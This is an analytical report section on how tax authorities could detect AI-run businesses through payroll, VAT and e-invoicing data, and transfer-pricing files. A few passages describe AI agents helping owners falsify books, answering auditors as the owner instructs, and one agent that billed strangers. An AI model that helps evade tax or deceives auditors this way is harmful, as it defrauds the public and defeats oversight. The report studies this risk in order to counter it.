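Firms were cutting payroll long before AI agents existed. Each of the usual reasons should leave evidence in some other record.

| Other explanation | Record to check | What it would contain if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors replaced employees | Reports of payments to contractors, or the contractors' own tax returns | Income for named people close to what the firm saved in wages |
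| Another domestic firm took over the work | Electronic invoices, then that supplier's payroll filing | A supplier with enough staff to do the work |
| The work moved abroad | Invoices and VAT entries for imported services, or the transfer-pricing file if the supplier is in the same group | A foreign supplier that sells the work of people |
| A downturn | VAT returns for the firm and its industry | Sales that fall along with payroll, including in industries with little exposure to AI |
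| One very productive owner | The owner's tax returns and the firm's invoices | A volume of sales that one person could plausibly produce |

Work done by people abroad is the hardest to distinguish from work done by AI, because in most countries the leading AI suppliers are also foreign. Both increase purchases of imported services, so the analyst needs the supplier's name and some idea of what it sells. Even that may not be enough, since a translation company in Manila might employ a hundred translators or none, and it would file its payroll in the Philippines.

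Contractors and domestic suppliers raise a similar difficulty, because they may be the ones using agents. The agency's former translators might now work for it as freelancers and have agents do the translating. The tax authority would find named people with plausible incomes and wrongly conclude that people were still doing the work. If a freelancer's income had tripled in a year, that would be a reason to check more closely.

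A downturn is easier to recognize because it also affects jobs that AI can't do. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues on this basis that AI is probably not behind the weak American job market, since unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. That argument is reasonable for the market as a whole, but it doesn't rule out an effect in particular occupations, and firms may well use a slump to replace people they would otherwise have kept. Analysts can't rely on employers' announcements either, because firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons, according to the French Treasury.

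The industry's usual sales per worker give a rough limit on how much a productive owner could sell alone. If translation agencies typically sell 100,000 euros per worker, an owner who sells 150,000 alone may just be good at the job. An owner who sells a million would have to work ten times as fast as the staff of an ordinary agency, so someone or something else is probably doing most of the work. The payroll filing cannot identify who or what, because it records only that ten people once drew wages and no longer do.

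Even a drop in payroll can appear only if the firm once had employees. An agency that used AI agents from its first day would have no staff to cut and might never file payroll at all. If it took customers from older agencies, their payrolls would shrink along with their sales, and an analyst could easily mistake that for an ordinary decline in trade.

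## What is lost when a business has few or no employees

A business that never hires anyone is missing from the payroll data, and its other records are harder to trust. Employees know what their firm pays them and much of what it sells, and they deal with the tax authority separately, so one of them may contradict an owner who declares false figures. Without payroll data, analysts have to look for AI-run businesses in declared sales, purchases and profit, so losing this check harms detection as well as tax revenue.

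### Why employees keep a firm's books honest

Tax authorities audit few people and impose modest fines, yet most people in rich countries pay most of what they owe. The standard economic theory, which treats evasion as a gamble on not being audited, predicts far more cheating than there is. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that the size of modern firms explains this compliance.

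Their model starts with the firm's need for accurate books. A family stall can trade in cash and write little down, but a large firm needs written records to plan production, borrow money and keep track of wages. It could keep a second, false set of books for the tax authority, but many of its employees would still work with the true ones.

The state requires both the firm and the employee to report the employee's pay, and it audits when the two reports differ. To cheat, the firm and the employee have to agree on the same false figure. If everyone could promise to stay silent forever, they would declare nothing and share the saved tax.

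In practice nobody can guarantee that silence. An employee may fall out with the boss, a new recruit may object, or someone may show an inspector the wrong file. Kleven and colleagues write ε for the chance that any one employee reveals the true books and N for the number of employees. The chance that nobody does is (1 − ε)^N, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of revealing the books in a given year. That number is an illustration, not an estimate from the paper.

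| Employees | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 | 87% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

The fine determines how high this chance must be to deter cheating. A firm that is caught repays the evaded tax plus a fine. If the fine equals the evaded tax, the firm pays twice what it evaded, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reaches 50%. That takes 69 employees if each has a 1% chance of exposing the firm. If the fine is half the evaded tax, it takes 110 employees.

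The translation agency was far below either number even with ten translators. By this reasoning, the tax authority loses little when such an agency replaces its staff with AI agents, because the chance of exposure was already only 10%. It loses much more if a business with no staff takes over the customers of a translation company that employs 200.

A government can also pay informants, for example 15% of whatever it recovers. An employee will then stay silent only if her share of the evasion is at least 15% of the total. No more than six people can each have a share that large, so in the model a seventh employee makes the scheme collapse. Real schemes can survive with more people, because an informant may lose her job and her friends. The United States has paid 15% to 30%, but for evasion above $2 million, which is more than the translation agency sells in a year.

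A reward for reporting tax evasion cannot work when only one person is in the business. Kleven and colleagues show this under the assumption that an audit succeeds only when an insider talks. That assumption is too strong, since auditors catch some evaders without an insider's help. Random audits of Danish firms in 2007 detected evasion worth 4.7% of revenue at firms with no employees, and much less at firms with more staff. The true figure for firms with no employees is probably a good deal higher, because auditors miss some of what small informal businesses hide. But firms with no employees may also handle more cash, so the number of employees may not explain the whole difference.

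A firm can also have many employees but few who know enough to expose it. Kleven and colleagues consider a version of the model in which each employee knows only about her own pay. A large firm still can't hide much of its wage bill, but it may be able to hide profit in a tax shelter that only a few accountants understand. A firm that handed its accounts to AI agents could reduce the number of those accountants to one or two. Its profits could therefore become easier to hide well before its payroll shrank enough to attract an analyst's attention.

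Kleven and colleagues also use the model to explain the growth of government. In the 14 rich countries they study, taxes were typically below 10% of GDP until about a century ago and later settled at 35% to 50%. All of the growth came from taxes that rely on third-party information, such as income tax and VAT. Kleven and colleagues don't consider whether taxes could fall again as a share of GDP if firms shed their staff. The fall might be only partial, because today's authorities have electronic invoices and bank reports that their predecessors lacked.

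### What audits have found

American and Danish audits show that people declare income far more accurately when someone else also reports it. The newest American figures are in the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Who else reports the income | Examples | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, who also withholds tax | Wages and salaries | 1% |
| A bank, pension fund or similar body, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
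| Nobody, or almost nobody | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% |

The IRS projected that people would underreport $381 billion of income tax for 2022. Income in the last row accounted for $179 billion of that, and wages for $9 billion. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, used a sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the authorities chose at random for thorough audits. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

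The American percentages come from audits of tax years 2014 to 2016, and the projections for 2022 are based on the assumption that people still misreport at the same rates. The IRS had planned to publish an estimate for 2023 in the fall of 2025. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, cites a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration has delayed it. In mid-November 2026 the 2022 figure was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). Even if it is published, the 2023 estimate will cover a year in which AI agents could do little paid work.

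The 55% also depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. McDermott (2023), in *The Federal Tax Gap*, a report for the US Congress, explains that auditors overlook some hidden income, so the IRS estimates what they would have found if every auditor had been as good as the best. According to research McDermott cites, this adjustment roughly tripled the estimates of underreported income for 2006 to 2013, mainly for income that no third party reports to the IRS. Even a third of 55% would be far above the rate for wages.

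These percentages describe individuals, including sole proprietors, and may not fit companies. The IRS projects that companies pay about 87% of their income tax on time, although it warns that its data on corporate cheating are incomplete. The 55% figure is therefore more likely to hold for a sole proprietor than for a company.

Misreporting on this scale would also distort the measure that a warning system relies on, AI-run firms' share of an industry's sales. Suppose all 100 translation agencies have true sales of 1 million euros each, and their owners are sole proprietors who hide 55% of their profit by leaving out sales. An agency with ten employees makes 250,000 euros of profit, so it hides 137,500 and declares sales of 862,500. An AI-run agency makes 700,000, so it hides 385,000 and declares sales of 615,000. If ten of the 100 agencies are AI-run, they have 10% of the industry's true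 sales but only 7% of its declared sales. If the true share doubled every year, an alert set at 10% would come about five months late.

An owner with 700,000 euros to declare may behave quite differently from the average sole proprietor, so the size of this delay is only a guess. The direction is more certain, because agents turn wages, which people rarely misreport, into profit, which they often misreport.

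### What disappears with the staff

The first loss is tax withholding. If the translation agency had withheld a fifth of its 600,000 euros in wages, the state would have received 120,000 euros a year in regular installments, before the translators could spend it. The owner calculates the tax on the extra profit and usually pays it later. The gap between 1% and 6% in the IRS figures suggests that withholding makes taxpayers more honest than reporting alone does, although pensions and dividends also differ from wages in other ways.

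The authority also loses the employees' personal tax returns, which it can compare with the firm's. An American employer reports each worker's pay to both the worker and the government, so each of ten translators could notice a wrong figure. Without employees' returns, the authority can compare the firm's return only with the owner's, and the two will match if she prepared both from the same false books. This loss may be smaller in countries where the state fills in people's returns, since Kleven and colleagues suggest that employees there may not know what their employer has reported.

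For some time after the change, the former translators can still expose what happened while they worked there, and they have less to lose than current staff. Japan lets dismissed workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and these claims help the government find employers who evaded payment. An agency that used AI agents from its first day would have no former employees to make such claims.

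An auditor also loses people to interview. She can question a bookkeeper away from the owner, and a bookkeeper may refuse to falsify an invoice in the first place. An agent is less likely to refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. One task was a game in which participants could gain by misreporting their income for tax, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release on the study. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. Newer models may refuse more often, but an owner could choose one that doesn't.

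Two hundred agents would not deter fraud as well as 200 employees. The formula for the risk of exposure assumes that each employee decides independently, so with enough employees, someone eventually reveals the fraud. Two hundred copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all make the same choice. If the first copy kept the false books secret, the other 199 would add little risk of exposure. An auditor could still question an agent, but the owner may have told it what to answer.

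Finally, the tax authority loses a workplace that its inspectors can visit. In *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018) studied 2,462 Norwegian firms, some of which the tax authority had chosen at random for fairly inexpensive on-site audits. The chosen firms afterwards reported 18% more in wages than the others, and the effect was stronger in firms with few employees. So employers and workers had been hiding pay together, mostly in the firms where the model predicts they could.

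An inspector visiting a translation office can count the people working there and compare the number with the payroll filing. An online business run by agents may have only a mailbox or the owner's apartment as its address, while the agents run in a data center that could be in another country. Visiting the data center would not help, since its computers serve many customers at once. Less is lost when an AI-run business has premises. An inspector could visit Andon Labs' shop or café and talk to the human staff.

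### Whether other evidence can replace employees

Kleven and colleagues point out that suppliers and clients, like employees, have evidence of what a firm does, and the VAT chain uses this evidence systematically. But each supplier or client usually knows only about its own dealings with the firm. A customer who paid the translation agency 5,000 euros can contradict a false invoice for that job, but doesn't know whether the agency declared its other sales.

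Agents may leave fuller records than people do. A manager who drops a supplier might never write down why, but the software that runs an agent can store every message it received, every price it considered and every payment it made. Conversation logs helped reporters work out who was behind the dismissal at Andon Market. An auditor with a year of such logs could reconstruct much of a firm's trade.

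But the person who would have to hand over the logs is often the person they would incriminate. The owner can normally delete the business's copy or set the software to keep less. If the agent runs on an AI company's computers, that company may also have a copy, for as long as its contracts and the law allow. An owner can avoid creating that second copy by downloading a model and running it on her own machine.

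An honest owner has a reason to disclose her logs, since she could use them to clear herself in an audit, but a dishonest owner will disclose them only if the law compels her. An AI company that volunteered its customers' logs would soon lose customers and might break privacy law. It would also have trouble recognizing evasion, because it usually doesn't know what its customers have declared to the tax authority, whereas an employee who sees the figure declared for her own pay knows at once if it is false.

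In the model, honest reporting depends on accurate records and on people who might reveal them. Replacing employees with AI agents could improve the records but leave fewer people to reveal them, making a tax authority less likely to receive a tip that starts an audit. During an audit, however, complete logs could be more useful than interviews with employees who remember different things, provided the auditor has the power to demand the logs before the owner deletes them.

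A third party's reports can make sellers more honest, at least in a laboratory. In *Bearing the burden*, Kotakorpi, Nurminen and Miettinen set up an experimental market in which sellers could lie about their sales to avoid tax. When only the sellers reported, 28% told the truth. When buyers also reported, 88% of sellers told the truth if reporting was free for buyers, and 64% did if buyers had to pay to report.

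An AI supplier already adds up each customer's bill, so it could report the total cheaply. Searching its logs for undeclared sales would cost far more and would require reading customers' private business. Bills are therefore a more realistic substitute for employees' knowledge than logs, though they show only what a firm paid for its agents, not what the agents earned.

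## Following value through VAT returns and electronic invoices

In countries with a VAT, firms report much of what is on their invoices, because they need those invoices to claim deductions. A firm has to keep reporting its sales and purchases even when it has no staff. VAT records can therefore replace some of the information an analyst loses when payroll filings stop.

### How the VAT chain works

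Suppose a paper maker sells paper to a printer for 100 euros. The printer turns it into calendars and sells them to a shop for 300, and the shop sells them to the public for 500. VAT of 20% is added to each price. For simplicity, the paper maker buys nothing.

| Euros | Sales | VAT charged | VAT deducted | VAT paid to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper maker | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Printer | 300 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
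| Shop | 500 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Each firm pays 20% of its own value added. The three payments total 100 euros, the same amount a 20% sales tax on the shop alone would raise. But the VAT also leaves a record of the two earlier sales in both the seller's and the buyer's books.

The printer could save 20 euros in VAT by writing 200 instead of 300 on its invoice to the shop. The shop would then deduct 40 instead of 60, so it would pay 20 more. The shop will insist on the true figure unless the printer compensates it, which would use up the whole saving. The shop would prefer an invoice for 400, but then the printer would owe an extra 20. If each records the figure it prefers in its own books, an auditor who compares the two will notice the mismatch.

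A member of the public cannot deduct VAT and so has little use for an invoice. The shop can offer the calendars for 550 euros in cash instead of 600 with VAT. The customer saves 50, and the shop keeps 550 instead of 500. Some governments have tried to make consumers ask for receipts by running lotteries with receipts as tickets or fining people who don't take one. A shop that hides sales may also want to hide the matching purchases, so the problem can spread to its suppliers.

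A business customer wants a correct invoice because it is worth money, whereas employees may expose false books out of honesty or anger. The customer's incentive should remain even if AI agents run both firms, as long as the agents pursue their own firm's profits.

### An experiment in Chile

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2013) tested the theory with the Chilean tax authority. In late 2008 and again five months later, the authority sent letters to a total of 102,031 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. After the first mailing, the median VAT payment of firms that received the letter rose by about 12% compared with those that received none, and the effect faded over about 18 months. Smaller groups received a letter praising Chileans' honesty about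 tax or one about the authority's website. Neither letter had a comparable effect, so firms were evidently responding to the threat of an audit.

Pomeranz compared sales to consumers with sales to other firms, among the 133,156 firms that made both. The letter raised the chance that a firm declared more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the rise was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Auditors can find hidden sales to firms more easily, because the buyer has a record of them. If firms had been hiding both kinds equally, the threat of an audit should have affected sales to other firms more. Pomeranz concludes that firms had been hiding less of their sales to other firms. This assumes that firms did not read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular, which the experiment could not test directly.

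A second experiment involved 5,600 mostly tiny, rural firms with suspicious tax returns. The authority told half of them months ahead that it would audit them. The warned firms' suppliers became 4.57 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while their customers' declarations hardly changed. This fits the theory, because a firm that expects an audit will ask for proper invoices for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales. An earthquake disrupted the audits, which covered only about 27% of the firms, but the share was almost the same for warned and unwarned firms.

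Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that officials could read only during an audit, yet the paper trail discouraged evasion even without electronic matching. Its effect depended on the threat of an audit, because firms suspected of evasion were already subject to VAT, but their trading partners changed their declarations only once an audit seemed likely.

Pomeranz's results also bear on how much a tax authority loses when a firm has no employees. Small firms responded more strongly to the letter than large ones, as we would expect if employees keep firms honest. But small firms also make more of their sales to consumers. Once Pomeranz allowed for that, the difference shrank by about two thirds on one measure and 40% on another. So a firm with no staff may still declare its sales fairly honestly if its customers are mostly businesses, as a translation agency's often are. In that case,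 the five-month delay calculated earlier for agencies that hide sales would be too pessimistic. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized results, because small and large firms differ in many other ways.

### The translation agency's VAT

The table applies a 20% VAT to the translation agency before and after it replaces its ten employees with AI agents. It assumes that all the agency's sales and purchases are subject to VAT and that its other suppliers are domestic.

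| Euros a year | Before | After, with a domestic AI supplier | After, with a foreign AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT charged to customers | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| VAT the agency charges itself on AI services | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| VAT deducted on AI services | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| VAT deducted on other purchases | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| VAT paid to the tax authority | 170,000 | 140,000 | 180,000 |

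When a business buys a service from abroad, the supplier usually charges no VAT. Under a procedure called the reverse charge, the buyer charges itself the tax and deducts the same amount. The agency's two entries of 40,000 therefore cancel out, and it pays the tax office 180,000. With a domestic supplier, it would pay the tax office 140,000, because it would already have paid 40,000 in VAT to the supplier, which owes that amount to the state.

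The VAT payment by itself is therefore a poor signal. Replacing the same ten translators with AI lowers it by 30,000 euros if the AI supplier is domestic and raises it by 10,000 euros if the supplier is foreign. An analyst needs the sales and purchase figures used to calculate the payment.

VAT also gives firms the least reason to report foreign purchases correctly. If the agency did not report the 200,000 euros it spends on foreign AI services on its VAT return, it would still owe 180,000 euros, and no domestic supplier would have a matching record. The figure should appear much later in its company tax return, because the agency would want to deduct the cost from its taxable profit. A bank or hospital has a reason to hide such a purchase, because most of its sales are exempt from VAT, so it cannot deduct most of the tax it charges itself.

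Even so, the agency remains visible in VAT returns. Its payroll filings stop, but it still declares sales of 250,000 euros every quarter, as would an agency that had used AI agents from its first day. Very small AI-run businesses may not appear, because many countries don't require firms with low sales to register for VAT. Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses, which made 12 sales between them, would probably not have had to register in such a country.

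### What an analyst would look for

The most direct evidence would be a shift in purchases toward AI and cloud services. A quarterly return would show the agency's purchases rising from 37,500 to 75,000 euros, but the increase could equally be payments to freelancers. Individual invoices would show that 50,000 of the 75,000 euros went to an AI company. A tax authority could keep a list of the VAT numbers of known AI and cloud suppliers and add up what each firm buys from them.

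Konishi and Kubo did something similar with private accounting data in *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs*. They used records from a cloud accounting service to track payments for generative AI by about 87,000 small and medium-sized Japanese firms from 2022 to 2025. Firms in different industries started paying at about the same time, so a jump in the number of firms that buy AI may reflect the release of a popular product more than any change in how firms operate.

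So many firms buy AI that a purchase alone doesn't identify an AI-run business. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, analyzed surveys of about 6,000 firms for the European Central Bank. According to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), around 70% of the firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant. Comparing a firm's AI bill with its payroll is more informative. The agency spends 20 euros on AI for every 100 euros of sales and nothing on wages, whereas a firm that spent the same on AI and still paid 60 euros in wages would look heavily AI-assisted. Any threshold for this ratio would need regular revision, because a fall in AI prices would shrink the bill without changing who does the work.

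A second sign is high value added without wages. Subtracting purchases from sales on the VAT return only approximates value added. Firms deduct the VAT on a machine or a building when they buy it, so one large purchase can make value added look close to zero for a quarter, and adding up a year of returns is safer. British returns include reverse-charge purchases in both total sales and total purchases. An equivalent British agency with a foreign AI supplier would therefore report sales of 1,200,000 and purchases of 300,000, and its value added would appear to be 900,000 instead of 700,000.

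If a firm has high sales per employee and a large AI bill, the AI did not necessarily cause the high sales per employee. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches the accounts of listed companies with the dates on which they first bought OpenAI's enterprise product. In several of its comparisons, companies that already had more revenue per employee were slightly more likely to buy the product. Comparing a firm's figures with its own earlier ones avoids some of this confusion.

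Agents might also change the pattern of invoices. An agency with human staff might send 40 invoices a month, nearly all in office hours. Agents could profitably accept much smaller jobs, perhaps 5,000 a month at about 17 euros each, and bill for them at any hour. However, online shops and parking apps have billed automatically for years, so the analyst would again need to look for a change within a firm or industry. A firm can also hide the pattern unintentionally if its software sends all the day's invoices at midnight or combines a month's jobs for one customer in a single invoice. A sudden surge of invoices from a new company may also come from a ghost firm, a fake company that bills for sales that never took place.

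### Why product codes may not isolate AI

AI services would be easier to trace if every invoice for them had a code that identified them. Mexico requires a product code from an official catalog on every line of an invoice. The European standard for electronic invoices has fixed code lists for items such as currencies, according to the European Commission's registry for the standard, but a product code is optional, so sellers can describe a service in their own words, such as "monthly subscription".

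Categories such as software licenses and cloud hosting can include both an AI agent and an ordinary payroll program. Many firms also buy AI bundled with other products. A cloud company's monthly bill may cover storage, email and the use of an AI model, and office software increasingly comes with AI features that a customer may never use. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers buys hardware and electricity but no AI service.

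Economic statisticians face the same difficulty. The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025) estimates AI investment in EU countries by multiplying investment in wider categories, such as software and databases, by an estimated AI share. The shares come from data on patents, university programs and the workforce. An ECB economic bulletin article (2026) notes that there is no standardized framework even for measuring digital investment in general. An estimated share may be good enough for a national total, but it cannot identify a particular firm, because it would assign some AI to every buyer of software.

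The list of suppliers' VAT numbers would work better than codes when the supplier sells little except AI. For the large cloud companies, the authority would still need to know how much of each bill was for AI.

### Real-time invoices and periodic returns

Waseem (2025) counts more than 40 countries that require firms to report individual transactions instead of only totals. Some accept a monthly file, and others receive each invoice electronically at or near the time of sale. Italy and Mexico have two of the most complete systems, while Britain still relies mainly on quarterly totals.

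| | Britain | Italy | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority receives | Totals of sales, purchases and VAT | Each invoice | Each invoice, and a receipt for each wage payment |
| How it receives them | The firm files a return | The seller sends the invoice through a state system, which checks it and passes it to the buyer | A company with state approval checks and stamps the invoice, then sends a copy to the authority |
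| Usual delay | Up to about four months for a sale at the start of a quarter | Up to 12 days after an ordinary sale | A few days at most after the seller creates the invoice |
| Whether it can identify a domestic AI supplier | No | Yes | Yes |
| How a foreign AI purchase appears | As part of the totals | In an electronic document that the buyer sends | In a separate monthly report on suppliers |

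In Italy and Mexico, an invoice normally has no legal effect until it has passed the check, so a buyer who wants to deduct the VAT has a strong reason to make the seller use the system. Mexico's system is especially promising for detecting AI-run business because it also covers wages. An analyst could compare a firm's sales, AI purchases and payroll without joining separate databases. The invoices also record the time of issue, not just the date. Italy's treatment of foreign services is useful too, since it records purchases that a British return would show only as part of a total.

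These systems probably help more by naming suppliers than by reporting quickly, because totals would not reveal AI purchases however soon they arrived. If AI-run firms' share of an industry doubled every year, it would grow from 10% to about 12.6% during a four-month delay. That would set the authority back somewhat, but far less than waiting for a company tax return.

Electronic invoicing systems can accept false invoices. They usually check that the format, tax numbers and arithmetic are valid, but they cannot verify that a billed service, such as a translation, was delivered. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent billed strangers $12,431, and its invoices might have passed such checks if it had used real customers' tax numbers.

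### The EU's new rules

The EU is introducing transaction reporting through reforms called VAT in the Digital Age. The table follows the timetable in the European Commission's *VAT in the Digital Age* (2026).

| Date | Main change | Use for detecting AI-run business |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Suppliers of electric-vehicle charging can declare consumer sales across the EU through one registration | Very little |
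| July 1, 2028 | Platforms for short-term rentals and passenger transport start collecting VAT when the host or driver doesn't; more foreign sellers come under the reverse charge | Some, in those industries |
| July 1, 2030 | Electronic invoices become the default, and firms report each cross-border sale to another business | Considerable |
| January 1, 2035 | Countries that already have real-time reporting of domestic sales must have adapted it to the EU rules | More comparable data between countries |

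From July 2030, the Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025) will require a firm that sells to a business in another EU country to issue the invoice within 10 days and report it to its tax authority at the same time. The buyer will have to report the purchase within five days of receiving the invoice. Countries may delay the 2028 platform rules until 2030, and the 2035 deadline could move if a review due in 2033 finds problems.

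The directive will not oblige countries to require reports on domestic sales, so an agency with only local customers may still appear in its own country only as a quarterly total. The directive covers services on which the buyer charges itself VAT, but the heading of the relevant chapter refers to supplies within the EU, so it is unclear whether a bill from an AI company in the United States counts. Even if it does, countries may excuse buyers from reporting, and a country that does so would receive no report of the bill, since the American seller would not normally report to an EU authority. If the same company bills through an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary will have to report its sales to firms in other EU countries.

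Consumer sales are mostly outside these reports, but the EU is giving platforms more responsibility for collecting VAT. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders agree on tighter VAT rules as customs data hub looms* (2026) reports that finance ministers agreed in November that, from July 2028, non-EU online platforms will be responsible for VAT on all goods they sell into the EU. The change covers only goods, so it would not help detect an AI-run business that sells translations to the public.

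### What the invoices will contain

For a service sold across an EU border, the main items in the seller's report will be the following.

| Field | How an analyst could use it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| VAT numbers of seller and buyer | To find both firms' payroll filings and trace purchases from AI suppliers | A group may sell through one company and employ people in another |
| Invoice number and date | To count invoices and notice sudden growth | There is no hour of issue |
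| Nature and extent of the service | To search for descriptions of AI services | The seller can choose vague words |
| Price before VAT | To find unusually small or cheap jobs | Firms without AI also cut prices |
| Seller's bank account | To find companies that share an account | Related companies may share one for ordinary reasons |
| Number of any invoice it corrects | To find firms that often bill wrongly | People make mistakes too |

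The directive adds the bank account to the required invoice details so that authorities can follow payments as well as goods. This could help if one owner used agents to start dozens of small companies, since their invoices might all direct customers to the same account.

None of these fields shows that an agent made the sale. The closest field in the European invoice standard is an optional seller contact, which can be a person, a department or an office. An AI-run agency could truthfully enter "sales department" there.

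The European Committee for Standardization revised the European e-invoicing standard this year, partly to prepare it for VAT reporting. The European Commission's *CEN releases new version of the European eInvoicing standard* (2026) reports that 17 EU countries supported the revision in the formal vote and the others abstained. VATupdate's *EU approves updated e-invoicing standard to support ViDA and cross-border B2B reporting* (2026) lists additions such as early payment discounts, bank details and invoices that cover several orders. A guide from the software company eConnect, *EN 16931, CIUS and PINT*, also lists delivery details for each line and a new specification for electronic receipts. The published summaries mention no field for an AI agent.

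An EU country could not add such a field on its own, because the directive requires the data on cross-border sales to be the same everywhere and prevents countries from imposing invoicing obligations beyond those it lists. Adding an agent field would require a change to EU law. A country can still ask a firm for more information during an audit, but that only helps once an analyst has picked out the firm.

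### What the United States lacks

The United States has no VAT, and most states tax retail sales instead. Pomeranz points out that the two taxes are equivalent in standard economic models but produce different information. In the calendar example, a sales tax would give the state a record of the shop's sales to the public but not of the paper maker's or printer's sales. Many states also leave most services untaxed, so a translation agency might have no sales tax to report.

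For such an agency, the first federal record of total sales is usually the annual income tax return. If it replaced its staff with AI agents in early 2026, quarterly payroll filings would soon show that wages had stopped. The return reporting its 2026 sales would not be due until April 2027, or October with an extension. Until then, an analyst would have trouble telling the agency from one that had lost its customers.

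The purchases are even harder to trace. American firms report many payments to freelancers, but generally not payments to corporations, so the IRS receives no routine report of what a firm pays an AI company. Income tax returns list costs in broad categories, without naming suppliers.

State taxes fill a little of this gap. Washington State taxes businesses on their gross receipts, including receipts from services, and many firms file monthly or quarterly. Its revenue department could compare these sales with the state's quarterly wage records, as a European authority could, but it would have no corresponding figure for purchases.

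AI suppliers have the missing information. *How Organizations Use AI* used OpenAI's customer records to date companies' first purchases. With similar data from the main suppliers, the IRS could begin to compare AI spending with payroll. But one researcher's access to one supplier's records is far from routine reporting, and the IRS would still lack up-to-date sales figures for the comparison.

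## Finding AI work in transfer-pricing and country-by-country reports

A company can have an affiliate (another company in the same group) buy AI services abroad, run the agents there and bill the company for the work. The company then records a purchase from the affiliate, whose VAT number would not be on any list of AI suppliers' numbers. To learn what the purchase was for, a tax authority has to turn to the group's transfer-pricing documents.

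In these documents, the group has to show that its internal prices follow the arm's-length principle, which requires affiliates to charge each other what independent companies would have charged in similar circumstances. The OECD describes this principle as the international consensus on valuing such transactions, and its guidelines (OECD, 2022) allow five methods of finding the price.

| Method | How it sets the price | Difficulty when agents do the work |
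|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | What independent companies charge for the same service | AI models have public prices, but a group's own customized agents don't |
| Resale price | The final customer's price, less a reseller's usual margin | Known margins mostly come from resellers with staff |
| Cost plus | The provider's costs plus a usual mark-up | The provider's profit shrinks as the work gets cheaper |
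| Transactional net margin | A price that leaves one company with a usual profit, such as 5% of its sales | The companies used for comparison employ people |
| Profit split | A price that divides the combined profit according to what each company contributes | Auditors usually judge contributions by what people do |

Cost-plus pricing can make automation look like decline. Suppose an affiliate in Manila spends 600 million euros a year on translators and is paid its costs plus 10%, for a profit of 60 million. If AI agents take over the same work for 200 million, its profit falls to 20 million. The Philippine tax authority would see sales, profit and payroll all fall sharply, much as if the affiliate had lost its customers.

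### What a large group has to file

The OECD's standard has three parts. The first, a master file, describes the whole group, including its main sources of profit and who owns its important intangible assets, such as software and brands. The second, a local file, covers one company's dealings with its affiliates, with the amounts and the contracts. It should also contain an organization chart, describe the people the local managers report to, and list the countries where those people have their offices. These details reveal more about who runs the business than an ordinary tax return does. But the requirements are written for human managers, so a group could complete the file correctly without mentioning agents.

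The third part is the country-by-country report. According to an OECD summary quoted in Tax Research UK's *The era of country by country reporting is arriving* (2014), it gives the following for each country, every year:

- revenue, which the form divides between outside customers and affiliates
- profit before tax
- income tax paid and accrued
- capital and retained earnings
- number of employees
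- tangible assets
- each company in the group and what it does

A country-by-country report has no figure for wages or purchases, so it cannot show how much a group spends on AI. The group may include contractors in its headcount if they take part in its ordinary operations. It describes each company's activity by choosing from a fixed list, which includes research, sales and holding intellectual property but not running AI agents.

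### The same work under two contracts

A group 1,000 times the size of the translation agency shows how much the contract matters. It sells 1,000 million euros of translations a year, and agents have replaced all 10,000 of its employees. A real group of this size would keep some managers, but omitting them simplifies the arithmetic. The group spends 200 million on AI services and 100 million on other purchases, which leaves a profit of 700 million. The home company sells to the customers, and a foreign affiliate buys the AI services and runs the agents.

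Under a cost-plus contract, the affiliate charges its costs plus 10%. Under a distributor contract, the home company keeps 5% of sales, as if it only resold the affiliate's translations, and pays the affiliate the rest. The table assumes tax rates of 25% at home and 10% abroad.

| Millions of euros a year | Home, cost plus | Affiliate, cost plus | Home, distributor | Affiliate, distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
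| Sales to outside customers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sales to the other company | 0 | 220 | 0 | 850 |
| AI services | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Other purchases | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Paid to the affiliate | 220 | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| Profit | 680 | 20 | 50 | 650 |
| Employees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income tax | 170 | 2 | 12.5 | 65 |

The agents do the same work in both cases, but the distributor contract moves 630 million euros of profit abroad and saves the group 94.5 million in tax. It also hides the pattern an analyst would look for in VAT returns. The home company has 680 million of value added and no wages under cost plus, but only 50 million of value added under the distributor contract, because the payment to the affiliate counts as a purchase.

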